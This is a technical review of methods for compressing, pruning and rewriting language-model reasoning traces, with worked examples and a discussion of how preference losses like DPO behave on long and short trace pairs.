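| Disordered thinking | Mixing several lines of thought | 61.6 | 77.1 |

One of their examples is a problem about the total mass after 100 grams of vinegar react with 5 grams of baking soda in a container that traps the gas. In the original trace, the model quickly reaches 105 grams, then writes out the chemical equation a second time, starts on molar masses, and repeatedly returns to whether the gas escapes. The rewrite drops the molar masses and the second equation but still confirms the answer several times.

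These ratings are weak evidence on some of the four flaws. The judge's prompt contains the trace but neither the problem nor a correct solution, so the judge has little basis for deciding whether the trace skipped something important. The rise in the underthinking score is also suspicious, because an editor that is told to keep the core ideas and usually shortens the text shouldn't add much depth. The judge may give tidier passages higher scores on everything.

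The judge's scores are more believable for repetition and disorder, which are easier to spot in the text. But the editing instruction asked for organization and coherence, so the judge was partly checking whether the model had followed that instruction. Shorter traces also tend to score higher, regardless of how they were shortened. A length penalty without rewriting raised the 8B model's score by 2.9 points, compared with 7.2 for self-rewriting.

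Two other judges, GPT-4o and Doubao-1.5-Lite, also preferred the 8B model's traces after self-rewriting. Their average scores were 52.2 and 64.6, compared with 79.3 from DeepSeek-V3, so an absolute score means little. Yao and colleagues report no human ratings, explaining that the traces are long and often require expert knowledge to follow.

### Choosing which traces to compress

TokenSqueeze begins with selection. If c of N samples for a problem are correct, it computes

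$$p = \frac{c}{N}, \qquad q = a(1-p), \qquad k = \lceil qc \rceil$$

and keeps the k shortest correct traces. The brackets mean rounding up, and a is a constant. The harder the problem, the larger the share q of its correct traces that survives.

Take a = 0.5 and 64 samples. With 60 correct, p is 0.9375, q is about 0.031, and qc is about 1.9, so k = 2. With 16 correct, q is 0.375 and qc is exactly 6, so k = 6. The table adds other cases, and the last column shows the value a = 0.2 that Zhang and colleagues used:

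| Correct out of 64 | Traces kept, a = 0.5 | Share of correct traces kept, a = 0.5 | Traces kept, a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 60 | 2 | 3% | 1 |
| 32 | 8 | 25% | 4 |
| 16 | 6 | 38% | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 50% | 1 |

The share of correct traces kept rises steadily with difficulty, but the number kept peaks when half the samples are correct. The rule keeps the shortest correct trace whenever k is at least 1. On hard problems, it keeps longer traces as well as short ones.

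When every sample is correct, k is 0 and TokenSqueeze drops the problem. Keeping one trace anyway would not produce a pair, because the method pairs each kept trace with longer incorrect ones, and there are none. TokenSqueeze therefore gets no pairs from the problems that self-rewriting depends on and that Hong and colleagues found most useful for shortening. For the eight traces A to H in the earlier example, either value of a gives k = 1, and the pairs are A over D and A over H.

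Zhang and colleagues tested these choices on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B before adding rewriting. With their rule, the model scored 57.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 53.3% when they kept only the shortest correct trace. Adding correct but much longer traces to the rejected side shortened correct responses by a further 8%, but accuracy fell to 52.3%. They suggest that rejecting correct traces blurs the difference between right and wrong reasoning.

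### Rewriting one step at a time

The second stage shortens the wording of the kept traces. For each step, the model samples 64 candidate replacements from the problem and the steps before it. Its context includes neither an editing instruction nor the step being replaced, so each candidate is something the model might have written at that point, unlike a rewrite made from a draft.

Next comes a test of whether the shorter wording loses anything that matters later. The method takes the text that followed the original step and computes the model's prediction for each token of it twice, once with the original step s_i in place and once with the candidate s′_i. It then adds up the differences:

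$$D \approx \sum_{j=1}^{\min(T,\,512)} D_{\text{KL}}\big(Q(\cdot \mid x, s_{<i}, s_i, t_{<j}) \,\|\, Q(\cdot \mid x, s_{<i}, s'_i, t_{<j})\big)$$

Here x is the problem, s_{<i} are the earlier steps, t_{<j} is the following text up to token j, T is the number of tokens that follow, and Q is the model's distribution over the next token. The method keeps the shortest candidate with D below 0.005.

Suppose a step in the pencil problem reads "Fifteen boxes hold 12 pencils each, so to get the total I multiply 15 by 12, which is 180." The candidate "15 × 12 = 180" should pass, because the model is just as likely to subtract 100 from 180 after reading it. "Now find the total" is about as short, but it omits the 180, so the model's predictions would change sharply where that number is next mentioned.

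The limit is tight. By Pinsker's inequality, if the true divergence is 0.005, no event in the following text can change in probability by more than √(0.005/2) = 0.05, or five percentage points. The method doesn't guarantee this bound, because it only estimates the divergence from a single continuation of at most 512 tokens. Also, as Zhang and colleagues write the formula, it tests each candidate after the original earlier steps rather than the rewritten ones, so small changes could add up across a trace with 200 steps. Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold after limited trials and list it among the method's weaknesses.

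The procedure also takes a lot of compute. A trace with 200 steps needs 12,800 candidates, and the model processes up to 512 further tokens to test each one. Self-rewriting needs one new trace and a short answer. TokenSqueeze does this computation only once, however, because Zhang and colleagues build the dataset before training begins.

The two stages shorten traces in different ways, as the results for correct responses from the 7B model show:

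| Training | AIME 2024: accuracy | AIME 2024: steps | AIME 2024: tokens per step | MATH-500: accuracy | MATH-500: steps | MATH-500: tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5% | 267 | 28.1 | 92.8% | 100 | 34.8 |
| Selection only | 57.3% | 199 | 29.1 | 92.8% | 55 | 35.1 |
| Selection and rewriting | 57.5% | 194 | 26.3 | 92.4% | 58 | 30.6 |

Selection removes steps, and rewriting makes the remaining ones shorter. On MATH-500, selection accounts for most of the total saving.

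Zhang and colleagues also replaced their rewriting stage with a prompt to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Training on its rewrites lowered accuracy to 39.1% on AIME 2024 and 79.0% on MATH-500, and made correct responses longer than with no rewriting. TokenSkip, an earlier method that deletes tokens it ranks as unimportant, lowered accuracy less on AIME 2024 (to 54.4%) but still reduced it to 84.3% on MATH-500. The GPT-4o-mini result shows that fluent rewriting by a capable model is not enough. The comparison doesn't show whether the cause was another model's style or the lack of a test on later predictions, because the GPT-4o-mini version differed in both.

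Across correct and incorrect responses, the fully trained 7B model used 51% fewer tokens on MATH-500, 31% fewer on AIME 2024, 27% fewer on AIME 2025 and 24% fewer on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Accuracy on LiveCodeBench rose from 31.3% to 35.0%. Some of that rise may come from responses that now finish within the 32,768-token limit, since the untrained model averaged 20,690 tokens on that test. The training loss is half DPO with an added length term and half SFT on the preferred traces.

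### Repairing wrong traces

Tidying a correct trace takes some editing skill, but a model that got a problem wrong may lack the knowledge to correct its trace. *Reflect, Rewrite, Repeat* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a stronger teacher model for the rewriting, so the rejected responses come from the model being trained and the preferred ones come from the teacher.

The model being trained answers an arithmetic problem once. If the answer and format are right, training moves on to the next problem. Otherwise, the teacher lists the errors and rewrites the response, repeating both steps if the rewrite fails the same check. A rewrite that passes becomes the preferred response, and the model's first attempt becomes the rejected one. The loss is DPO with each log ratio averaged over the response's tokens, and the reference model is the version from the previous round. An optional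 SFT stage then trains the model on the preferred responses and on correct answers it later produces itself.

In one example, the problem is −(−(50 + 92) × 47 − 30) + 4 − 2. The model drops the inner minus sign, calculates 142 × 47 as 6,654 instead of 6,674, and answers −6,622. The teacher identifies both mistakes, but the first rewrite restores the sign in one line, drops it again in the next, and ends with the same wrong answer. A later rewrite works through the nested signs one by one, checks the multiplication, and gets the correct answer, 6,706.

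Wang and colleagues trained on only 700 such problems. The submitted version of *Reflect, Rewrite, Repeat* gives these accuracies for Qwen2.5-7B with two different teachers:

| Test | Before training | Teacher: Amazon Nova Premier | Teacher: DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.1% | 88.3% | 88.6% |
| MATH-500 | 62.4% | 63.6% | 64.8% |
| AIME 2024, best of 10 tries | 30.0% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
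| AIME 2025, best of 10 tries | 20.0% | 16.7% | 30.0% |
| Joining the last letters of words | 40.7% | 53.3% | 40.7% |

The abstract reports gains to 88.6% on GSM8K, 30.0% on AIME 2025 and 53.3% on the letter task, but no single model achieved all three. Only the gain on GSM8K is consistent across teachers. The AIME results are also based on only 30 problems per year.

The teacher's list of errors appears to matter. Without it, the model trained with Nova Premier scored below the untrained model on both MATH-500 (57.6%) and the letter task (35.3%). Repeated rewriting also removed some bad reasoning that an answer check would miss. The researchers read 164 cases by hand and found 23 in which the first successful rewrite reached the right answer through flawed logic, a number that fell to 8 by the last round.

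Wang and colleagues use a teacher because small models often write self-critical phrases without correcting anything. They expect models to take over the teacher's role as the models get better at self-evaluation, but they did not test this.

### Changing the form of the reasoning

A model can rewrite a trace by editing an outline of it rather than polishing its prose. In *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025) have a Qwen3 model summarise its trace paragraph by paragraph as a list of steps, add or remove steps, and expand the new list into a full trace. The model then answers from that trace. Some traces exceed 20,000 tokens and would not fit in the model's context together with an edited copy, a problem that editing the summary avoids.

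The corrections target habits rather than particular mistakes. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct described how traces from the small Qwen3 models differed from those of Qwen3-32B, and the researchers then checked which habits went with correct answers. In the smallest model, checking that a method applies to the problem was associated with correct answers, and going over the same information repeatedly was associated with wrong ones. Editing the summaries accordingly raised accuracy on GPQA by 3.3% to 5.7% for the 0.6-, 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. The edited traces also did better than traces expanded from unedited summaries, so the gain did not come from summarising alone. For the 1.7B model, summarising did so much harm that even the edited traces were worse than the originals.

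All this happens while the model is answering. The edited traces could serve as preferred responses in DPO, but Chen, Mao and colleagues leave training to future work.

*Metacognitive Reuse* (Didolkar, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) keeps only the reusable part of a trace. A model solves a problem, reviews its solution, and writes down short named procedures, called behaviors. One example, "systematic_counting", is a reminder to count possibilities digit by digit without overlap. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B produced 785 behaviors from 1,000 MATH problems. Putting relevant ones in the prompt shortened reasoning by up to 46% at similar or better accuracy, because the model could recall a result instead of deriving it again.

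The same model can also retry a problem using procedures from its own earlier attempts at it. This did up to 10% better than simply asking the model to criticise and revise its first attempt, though it used more tokens. Neither use changes the model's parameters.

In a third experiment, Didolkar and colleagues do train on solutions written with the procedures. The 70B model wrote the solutions with the procedures in its prompt, and four other models were trained with SFT to reproduce them from the problem alone. These models were more accurate at nearly every token limit than models trained on the 70B model's ordinary traces, and they used fewer tokens. Better answers in the training data cannot explain much of this, since 44.4% of the new solutions were correct compared with 42.7% of the ordinary ones. But the trained models did not write the solutions, so this is distillation from a larger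 model. Didolkar and colleagues leave open whether a model can improve itself by training on solutions it wrote with its own procedures.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Native Parallel Reasoner*, train a model entirely on its own traces in a new form, but the model samples those traces afresh and never edits an old one. Each trace contains blocks in which the model lists one or more plans, works through each plan separately, and then compares the results. Simply imposing this format on Qwen3-4B-Instruct cut its accuracy on AIME 2025 from 47.5% to 17.5%, so the researchers introduced it in three stages:

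- Reinforcement learning with a variant of GRPO teaches the format. A response in the wrong format gets a penalty. One in the right format gets 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one.
- The resulting model generates training data. The researchers keep traces with a correct answer and a valid format, return to the original model, and train it on them with SFT. From this stage on, the branches of a block cannot read one another, so the model can write them at the same time.
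- A second round of reinforcement learning rewards correct answers only. Wu and colleagues drop GRPO's clipping here, because it can block learning on the special tokens that open and close the branches.

Average accuracy over eight tests fell from 63.7% to 59.0% after SFT, then rose to 65.0% after the final stage. SFT in ordinary sequential form gave 58.2%, so the parallel format does not seem to have caused the drop. Qwen3-4B in its non-thinking mode rose from 39.9% to 58.9% and then to 64.4%. The finished instruct model generated up to 4.6 times as many tokens per second as a sequential model. This figure measures generation speed, not how many tokens the model needs to reach an answer.

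## How are unneeded steps found and deleted?

Deleting steps changes a trace less than rewriting it does, because the model wrote every remaining sentence while solving the problem. Only the joins between sentences are new. Most of the work is deciding what to cut. Some methods re-test the answer after each cut, others use the model's attention or compare several traces for the same problem, and one has a separate model decide.

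### Cutting until the answer breaks

ThoughtFold, the method of Liu and colleagues, searches every correct trace that the model produces during GRPO training. It splits the trace into steps and cuts in two phases:

- **From the end.** The method keeps the first half of the steps, adds the marker that closes the reasoning, and makes the model answer at once. If the answer is right, it tries a shorter opening. If the answer is wrong, it tries a longer one. This binary search looks for the shortest opening that still gives the right answer.
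- **From the inside.** The method ranks the remaining steps by attention. Attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes when a model computes a new one, and a step's score is the average weight from the answer's tokens to the step's tokens. A second binary search then looks for the smallest share of top-ranked steps that still gives the right answer.

Each test samples four answers and keeps the cut if at least three are correct. Very long answers count as failures, which makes it harder for the model to redo the deleted steps in its answer.

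Suppose a cinema sells 146 adult tickets at 13 dollars, 87 child tickets at 8 dollars and 64 senior tickets at 11 dollars. How much does it take? The model writes six steps:

1. Adult tickets: 146 × 13 = 1,898.
2. Maybe an average ticket price is quicker. No, the groups differ in size.
3. So one group at a time. Child tickets: 87 × 8 = 696.
4. Senior tickets: 64 × 11 = 704.
5. 1,898 + 696 + 704 = 3,298.
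6. Check: 1,900 + 700 + 700 = 3,300, which is close.

The search might then go as follows, with each test producing a preference pair:

| Phase | Steps kept | Answer | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End | 1–3 | wrong | 1–6 | 1–3 |
| End | 1–5 | right | 1–5 | 1–6 |
| End | 1–4 | right | 1–4 | 1–5 |
| Inside | 1, 4 | wrong | 1–4 | 1, 4 |
| Inside | 1, 3, 4 | right | 1, 3, 4 | 1–4 |

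With only three steps, the model must work out the senior tickets and the total unaided, and in this example it fails. The full trace therefore becomes the preferred response and the three-step version the rejected one. Step 5 can be removed even though it contains the answer, because the model can add three numbers as it replies. In the second phase, keeping the top half of the four steps removes the child tickets, and the answer is wrong again. Keeping three quarters removes only the idea about average prices. Step 3 then opens with "So one group at a time", which responds to a deleted sentence. A masked loss, explained in the next section, restricts training to selected parts of each pair.

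The search takes little compute. A 200-step trace needs at most eight tests, or 32 short answers, in the first phase, while TokenSqueeze samples 12,800 candidate steps for a trace of that length. However, binary search relies on every shorter opening failing whenever a longer one fails. If a trace reaches the right answer early, moves to a wrong one and later returns to the right one, this condition doesn't hold, and the search may keep the whole detour.

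Liu and colleagues tested each part of the search on Qwen3-8B. These are averages over five benchmarks:

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 77.08% | 9,932 |
| With cuts from the end only | 78.68% | 6,628 |
| With both phases, inner steps chosen at random | 77.90% | 6,511 |
| With both phases, inner steps chosen by attention | 79.00% | 5,874 |

Cutting from the end accounts for about four fifths of the total saving. Random inner cuts saved another 117 tokens and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, while attention-guided cuts saved 754 and raised it by 0.3. These accuracy changes are small, but if the drop is real, a cut can pass the method's test and still make poor training data, because the random cuts had to pass it too.

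Liu and colleagues use attention to rank candidate steps for deletion, and the test determines which steps are deleted. They don't claim that attention captures every dependency between steps. The choice of layer barely matters, since scores from the model's first, middle and last layers all led to accuracy between 78.7% and 79.0%.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's output shrank the most, by 56%, while its average accuracy rose from 64.6% to 67.4%. That rise is probably overstated, because Liu and colleagues measured the untrained model at only 85.8% on MATH-500, whereas Hong and colleagues measured 92.2% and Zhang and colleagues 92.8%.

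### Saliency pruning

*CRISP* (Lan, Dai and Li, 2026) also uses attention to guide a more elaborate edit, but measures it from the marker that closes the reasoning rather than from the answer. In the deeper layers of two distilled reasoning models, the answer's tokens attend mostly to this marker and little to the reasoning itself, so *CRISP* treats the marker as a summary of the trace. It defines a step's saliency as the step's share of the marker's attention.

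To test the idea, researchers removed steps from traces on GSM8K and MATH-500 and measured perplexity, which is higher when the final answer is less predictable to the model. Removing the most salient steps raised perplexity sharply, while removing the least salient ones raised it only slightly. Removing steps at random had an effect between the two.

The method goes through a trace from start to finish and chooses among four operations. What it may do with a step depends on the step's saliency and on its similarity to the last step kept:

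| Step | Permitted operations |
|---|---|
| Very similar to the last step kept | Fuse the two |
| Otherwise, in the lowest 20% for saliency | Prune or rewrite |
| Otherwise, in the middle 50% | Rewrite |
| Otherwise, in the highest 30% | Keep or rewrite |

Where there is a choice, the method takes the operation with the highest value of

$$\log P(\text{answer with the result}) - \log P(\text{answer without it}) - 0.005 \times \text{length}$$

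where P is the model's probability of the correct answer given the text so far. Pruning scores zero, since it adds nothing and costs nothing. A 100-token rewrite therefore has to make the answer at least e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely to beat pruning.

Saliency pruning rewrites steps more often than it deletes them. Lan and colleagues report that 57.2% of operations were rewrites, 18.2% were fusions and 3.2% left a step unchanged. The remaining fifth or so were deletions. The edited traces had 62% fewer steps, but the average step was 22.5% longer.

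One example asks for the difference between the sum and the product of 1/2 and 1/3. The model calculates 5/6 − 1/6 = 4/6, simplifies it to 2/3, and then double-checks everything. The method deletes the two steps that first reach the answer and rewrites the double-check, which repeats them. When a trace contains the same calculation twice, either copy can count as redundant.

These edits leave gaps, so another model, DeepSeek-V3, repairs the result. It receives the problem, the original trace and the shortened draft, with instructions to fill in missing algebra and restore the flow. Lan and colleagues then train the original model on the repaired traces with SFT, without any preference pairs. The repair matters a great deal:

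| MATH-500 accuracy | Before training | Trained on unrepaired traces | Trained on repaired traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 78.2% | 57.6% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 87.4% | 70.6% | 84.2% |

Repair also shortened the trained 7B model's output, from 1,588 tokens to 1,146. Broken joins are thus a serious problem for SFT, which trains the model to reproduce them. The results don't show that the 7B model could have repaired its own traces, because a much larger model repaired them.

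Across GSM8K, MATH-500 and the AMC 2023 competition, the 7B model used 58% fewer tokens, and its average accuracy rose from 83.6% to 83.9%. Accuracy fell by 0.7 points on GSM8K and 3.2 on MATH-500. The average rose only because of a five-point gain on the AMC problems, which is two questions out of 40.

### What counts as redundant?

*ChainPrune* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combines parts of different traces by merging 16 sampled traces into a tree. The shortest trace forms the trunk. For each of the others, the method looks for a step that means nearly the same as one already in the tree, and tests the match by swapping the two steps. If the swap increases the uncertainty of the model's predictions by no more than a small tolerance, the rest of that trace becomes a branch. Every path through the tree is then a candidate trace, including paths that no single sample followed.

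Pan and colleagues argue that counting tokens alone misses some redundancy, because a trace can use few tokens and still break the work into many tiny steps. In their training data, the correct trace with the fewest tokens also had the fewest steps for only 33.95% of questions. They therefore prefer a correct trace that has both the fewest tokens and the fewest steps. If there isn't one, they take the trace with the fewest tokens among those that no other trace beats on both measures.

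Step counts are a doubtful measure, however, because Pan and colleagues count a new step at every blank line. Their example is the sum of 147, 264, 189 and 200. One trace has 242 tokens in 13 steps, and another has 348 tokens in 6 steps. The 13 steps are mostly small pieces of arithmetic, while three of the 6 steps only re-check a total the model has already found.

For a closer look, Pan and colleagues had GPT-4o split MATH-500 traces into steps by meaning. Three reasoning models then voted on whether each step was faulty, redundant or a failed attempt at reflection, and people settled cases of strong disagreement. The table compares DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B before and after training:

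| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant steps | 132 | 45 |
| Invalid reflections | 124 | 47 |
| Faulty steps | 102 | 43 |
| Average steps per response | 146 | 72 |

The first three rows can't be averages per response, because they add up to more steps than a typical response contains. If they are totals, much of the improvement comes from writing half as many steps. Per step, redundancy fell by about 31% and faults by about 15%.

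The trained model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 92.4% to 93.0%, and its average output fell from 4,621 tokens to 2,643. Merging seems to contribute only part of this. When Pan and colleagues used the same loss on pairs built by plain selection, accuracy was 92.8%, and merging made correct responses just 9% shorter than that. On AIME 2024, merging shortened them by 6% and accuracy was 2.5 points higher. (Pan and colleagues also analyse what plain DPO does to such pairs, a subject for the next section.)

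### Dropping the summary

A much simpler edit leaves the reasoning trace unchanged and deletes only the solution summary that a reasoning model usually writes between its trace and its final answer. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) describes this method, called reformatting. The method then trains the model on the edited responses with SFT.

Reformatting cut Qwen3-8B's average output over seven benchmarks by 10%, from 8,295 tokens to 7,475, and accuracy went from 69.9% to 70.1%. Sampling eight responses per problem and training on the shortest correct one shortened output about as much, to 7,536 tokens, with 69.7% accuracy. Reformatting requires no search and no judgement about individual steps, and it joins text only between the reasoning and the answer.

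The summary has little effect on accuracy because the model has already found its answer by then. It may still be the part people would most like to read. The paper's ethics statement acknowledges that removing it might make the reasoning harder to follow.

### Using a separate editor

*CLORE* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses another model to delete unneeded steps. During reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B-Instruct reads each correct trace and removes repetition, illegible or irrelevant passages, and anything after the solution is established. It is told not to paraphrase or reorder, and in practice it added almost no new tokens. A smaller 1.7-billion-parameter editor worked nearly as well. Training then uses the edited trace and a pair made from the edited and original versions. The next section examines the loss used for this training.

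Some deletions are hard to object to. In one trace, the model lapsed into a mix of broken code, Chinese fragments and stray names, then recovered and solved the problem. Removing the garbled passage cut the trace from 2,192 characters to 1,126.

In two other examples, the editor deleted the model's checks of its answer. In the first, the model solved a problem about a geometric series and then wrote Python code that confirmed the answer. In the second, the model found the right answer to a problem about logarithms, but its Python check returned "False" because of a rounding error. The model tried again, got the same result, and re-derived the answer by hand. The editor deleted both failed checks and the re-derivation, which together made up 62% of the trace.

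A filter discards an edited trace if its final answer is no longer correct. This test is weaker than ThoughtFold's because the editor leaves the final answer in place. The filter therefore checks only that the answer is still there, not whether the model could reach it from the remaining steps.

Wu and colleagues added their method to GRPO and to three kinds of training that already discourage length. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B:

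| Training | Accuracy, without → with the editor | Tokens, without → with the editor |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 52.2% → 52.3% | 3,081 → 2,460 |
| DAPO, with a penalty for overlong responses | 53.0% → 51.3% | 2,461 → 1,966 |
| Training Efficient, with a reward for relative brevity | 51.7% → 51.6% | 2,816 → 2,640 |
| ThinkPrune, with a length limit | 50.3% → 52.1% | 2,723 → 2,302 |

Adding the editor to GRPO shortened output by a fifth without lowering average accuracy. But DAPO without the editor produced responses of the same length and was slightly more accurate, so a length penalty did as well here without a second model. The editor helped more with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model used in the examples above. Adding it to GRPO cut that model's output by 38% and raised its average accuracy from 43.8% to 45.7%.

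Accuracy fell in 18 of the 40 comparisons across the two models, which the averages don't show. When Wu and colleagues added the editor to DAPO on the DeepSeek model, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.0% on AIME 2025 and from 29.0% to 26.5% on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems. When they added it to Training Efficient on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy fell from 64.4% to 58.8% on MATH-500. Their summary score combines accuracy and length, so it can rise even when accuracy falls. For DAPO on AIME 2025, it rose from 1.02 to 1.12 despite the 3.7-point drop in accuracy.

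### Does a surviving answer make a step unneeded?

All of these methods treat text as removable if the model still gets the right answer without it, although they test this in different ways. One difficulty is that the model may not need the trace at all. If it can answer the pencil problem from the start of this report with no reasoning, every opening of the trace passes ThoughtFold's test. The search, as Liu and colleagues describe it, can then shrink the trace to nothing, unless it first reaches its limit on the number of tests. The deleted steps may have been good reasoning, but the test can't separate good steps from bad ones when the problem is this easy.

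A correct answer after a cut is weaker evidence that the deleted steps were unneeded if the model could have answered without reasoning. This is a bigger problem on MATH-500 than on AIME 2024. *Correct, Concise and Complete* compares Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched on and off, using a score that combines accuracy and brevity. The scores were 81.7 with reasoning and 81.3 without on MATH-500, and 68.6 and 21.9 on AIME 2024. The score favours short responses, so the near-tie on MATH-500 doesn't mean equal accuracy, and the model can still show some working in its answer when reasoning is off.

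A harmful cut can also pass by chance. A cut that lowers the model's probability of answering correctly from near certainty to 80% still has an 82% chance of passing, which requires at least three correct answers out of four. A cut that lowers the probability to 60% has a 48% chance. The search tries several cuts on each trace, which makes it more likely that a harmful one will pass.

Checks are harder to handle because they are useful only when there is an error to catch, and most correct traces don't contain one. Suppose a model's first answer is right in 95 of 100 attempts, and a check catches four of the five errors. With the check, the model gets 99 right. In 95 of those 99 traces, the answer stays right when the check is deleted, so a search would classify the check as unneeded. In the other four, deleting only the check would leave the wrong answer. But a search could also delete the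 error along with the check and keep only the corrected calculation. A model that learns from these edits to stop checking would fall to 95 right.

After the SFT stage, *Correct, Concise and Complete* trains the model with GRPO and subtracts from the reward a penalty equal to the share of tokens that come after the first correct answer. The penalty applies when the model checks an answer that was already right, but not when it corrects a wrong one.

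In the example above, suppose that the solution takes 600 tokens and the check takes 100. The penalty is then 100/700, or 0.14, in 95 of the 100 attempts. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.85 with the check and 0.95 without it, so training favours dropping the check despite the four lost answers. With these lengths, checking raises the average reward only if the first answer is wrong more than about 15% of the time. The reward therefore encourages more checking on harder problems, as intended, but it also trades some accuracy for shorter traces.

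The paper's results fit this account. After reformatting and training with this reward, Qwen3-8B kept its accuracy on MATH-500 (93.8%, from 93.6%) with half the tokens, but fell from 68.5% to 62.4% on AIME 2025. ThoughtFold training avoided such a loss, as Qwen3-8B kept its accuracy on AIME 2025 (65.4%, from 65.2%) while its output fell by 37%. This may be partly because ThoughtFold also trains on cuts that made the answer wrong, but Liu and colleagues didn't test the method without those pairs.

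## What does a preference loss learn from a long trace and a short one?

DPO compares two traces, so its loss can fall while the model becomes less likely to write either of them. With β = 0.1, suppose that training on one pair could end in either of these ways:

| Result | Preferred trace, change in log-probability | Rejected trace, change in log-probability | Gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred trace gains | +10 | −50 | 60 | 0.0025 |
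| Both traces lose | −10 | −80 | 70 | 0.0009 |

The loss can fall even when both traces become less likely, although the model has then moved away from the trace it was supposed to learn. If the natural logarithm of a trace's probability falls by 10, the probability is divided by about 22,000. Spread over 1,000 tokens, that is a drop of only about 1% per token, so it may do no visible harm. It can do harm if it continues over many updates or is concentrated in a few important tokens.

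Researchers use the term "likelihood displacement" for this fall in the preferred response's probability. The preference loss doesn't determine which responses gain that probability, so it may move to an equally good trace with different wording or to a wrong one.

### How a long rejected trace drags down a short one

Both pencil traces from the start of this report open with the same two calculations. Those tokens have the same probability in both traces and cancel in the DPO loss, so the loss doesn't push their probability up or down. One trace then states "The answer is 80", and the other states it after three checks. DPO raises the probability of that sentence in the first context and lowers it in the second. The model uses the same parameters in both contexts, so the two updates interfere. The checks also add many more tokens whose probability DPO lowers.

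Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, which are the directions in parameter space that raise each one fastest. A small DPO update changes the log-probabilities in proportion to

$$\text{preferred: } \|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l \qquad\qquad \text{rejected: } g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2$$

Suppose g_w has length 1, g_l has length 2, and their dot product is 1.5. The preferred trace's log-probability then changes by −0.5 and the rejected trace's by −2.5. The gap widens by 2, which lowers the loss, even though both traces become less likely.

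Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected traces. The preferred trace loses probability when the cosine of the angle between them exceeds ‖g_w‖/‖g_l‖. This can't happen if the gradients are equally long, but if g_l is twice as long, any cosine above 0.5 is enough. Longer traces tend to have longer gradients because they add more terms, and the gradients of two solutions to the same problem tend to point in similar directions. The preferred trace is therefore more likely to lose probability when it is short and the rejected trace is long.

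*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) named this coupling gradient entanglement. Pan and colleagues looked for it while training on pairs with a shorter preferred trace. They followed 1,000 pairs under DPO:

| Change during training | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both traces became less likely | 75.4% |
| Both became more likely | 21.2% |
| Preferred became more likely, rejected less likely | 3.4% |

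They also tested SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model and divides each trace's log-probability by its length, so a long trace has no extra weight just for being long. A shared opening is pushed up slightly overall, because each token counts for more in the shorter trace. But the probabilities of both traces still moved in the same direction in 85.6% of pairs. Correcting for length helps only partly, presumably because the traces are still so similar.

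Pan and colleagues built preference pairs using the rule from Kimi k1.5, which prefers the shortest correct trace to much longer correct ones and to longer incorrect ones. Training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on these pairs with DPO also lowered its accuracy, from 54.8% to 51.3% on AIME 2024 and from 92.4% to 90.4% on MATH-500. On the programming test LiveCodeBench, accuracy fell from 31.3% to 17.0%, although the training problems were all mathematics. In a similar run by Zhang and colleagues, it fell from 31.3% to 24.8%.

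Displacement is a plausible cause of these falls, but preferring traces that are too short could also cause them. Changing the loss while keeping the same pairs is a better test.

### Adding a likelihood term

The simplest repair adds an SFT term for the preferred trace:

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

In the opening example, even λ = 0.0001 reverses the order. Measured from the preferred trace's starting probability, the total loss is then 0.0015 if that trace gains probability and 0.0019 if both traces lose it. DPO's gradient on a pair is proportional to σ(−z), where z is the value inside the sigmoid, and this factor shrinks from 0.5 to 0.0025 as the gap grows from 0 to 60. The added likelihood term stays effective for longer because its gradient doesn't shrink in this way.

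This is the term in Pang and colleagues' iterative method, which beat plain DPO by 11 points on GSM8K in its first round.

The term also helps when the aim is brevity. The next table compares losses on three sets of pairs, all with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Pan and colleagues used the Kimi and *DAST* selection rules, and Zhang and colleagues used the pairs from TokenSqueeze. Token counts cover correct responses only.

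| Pairs | Loss | AIME 2024: accuracy | AIME 2024: tokens | MATH-500: accuracy | MATH-500: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi rule | DPO | 51.3% | 6,144 | 90.4% | 2,777 |
| Kimi rule | DPO + likelihood | 55.8% | 6,077 | 92.8% | 2,373 |
| *DAST* rule | SimPO | 53.8% | 6,909 | 91.8% | 3,264 |
| *DAST* rule | DPO + likelihood | 58.3% | 6,188 | 92.8% | 2,572 |
| TokenSqueeze | DPO | 48.3% | 4,300 | 91.6% | 1,974 |
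| TokenSqueeze | SFT | 56.0% | 5,734 | 91.8% | 2,271 |
| TokenSqueeze | DPO + likelihood | 57.0% | 5,420 | 92.6% | 1,865 |

Accuracy was higher with the likelihood term in all six comparisons, and the margin was much larger on AIME. The *DAST* comparison also replaces SimPO with DPO, so it doesn't isolate the term's effect. Correct responses were also shorter with the term in five of the six comparisons. In the exception, plain DPO on the TokenSqueeze pairs gave shorter correct responses, but the model solved fewer AIME problems. The problems it no longer solved were probably among the harder ones, which need longer traces, so its average length may make it look more concise than it was.

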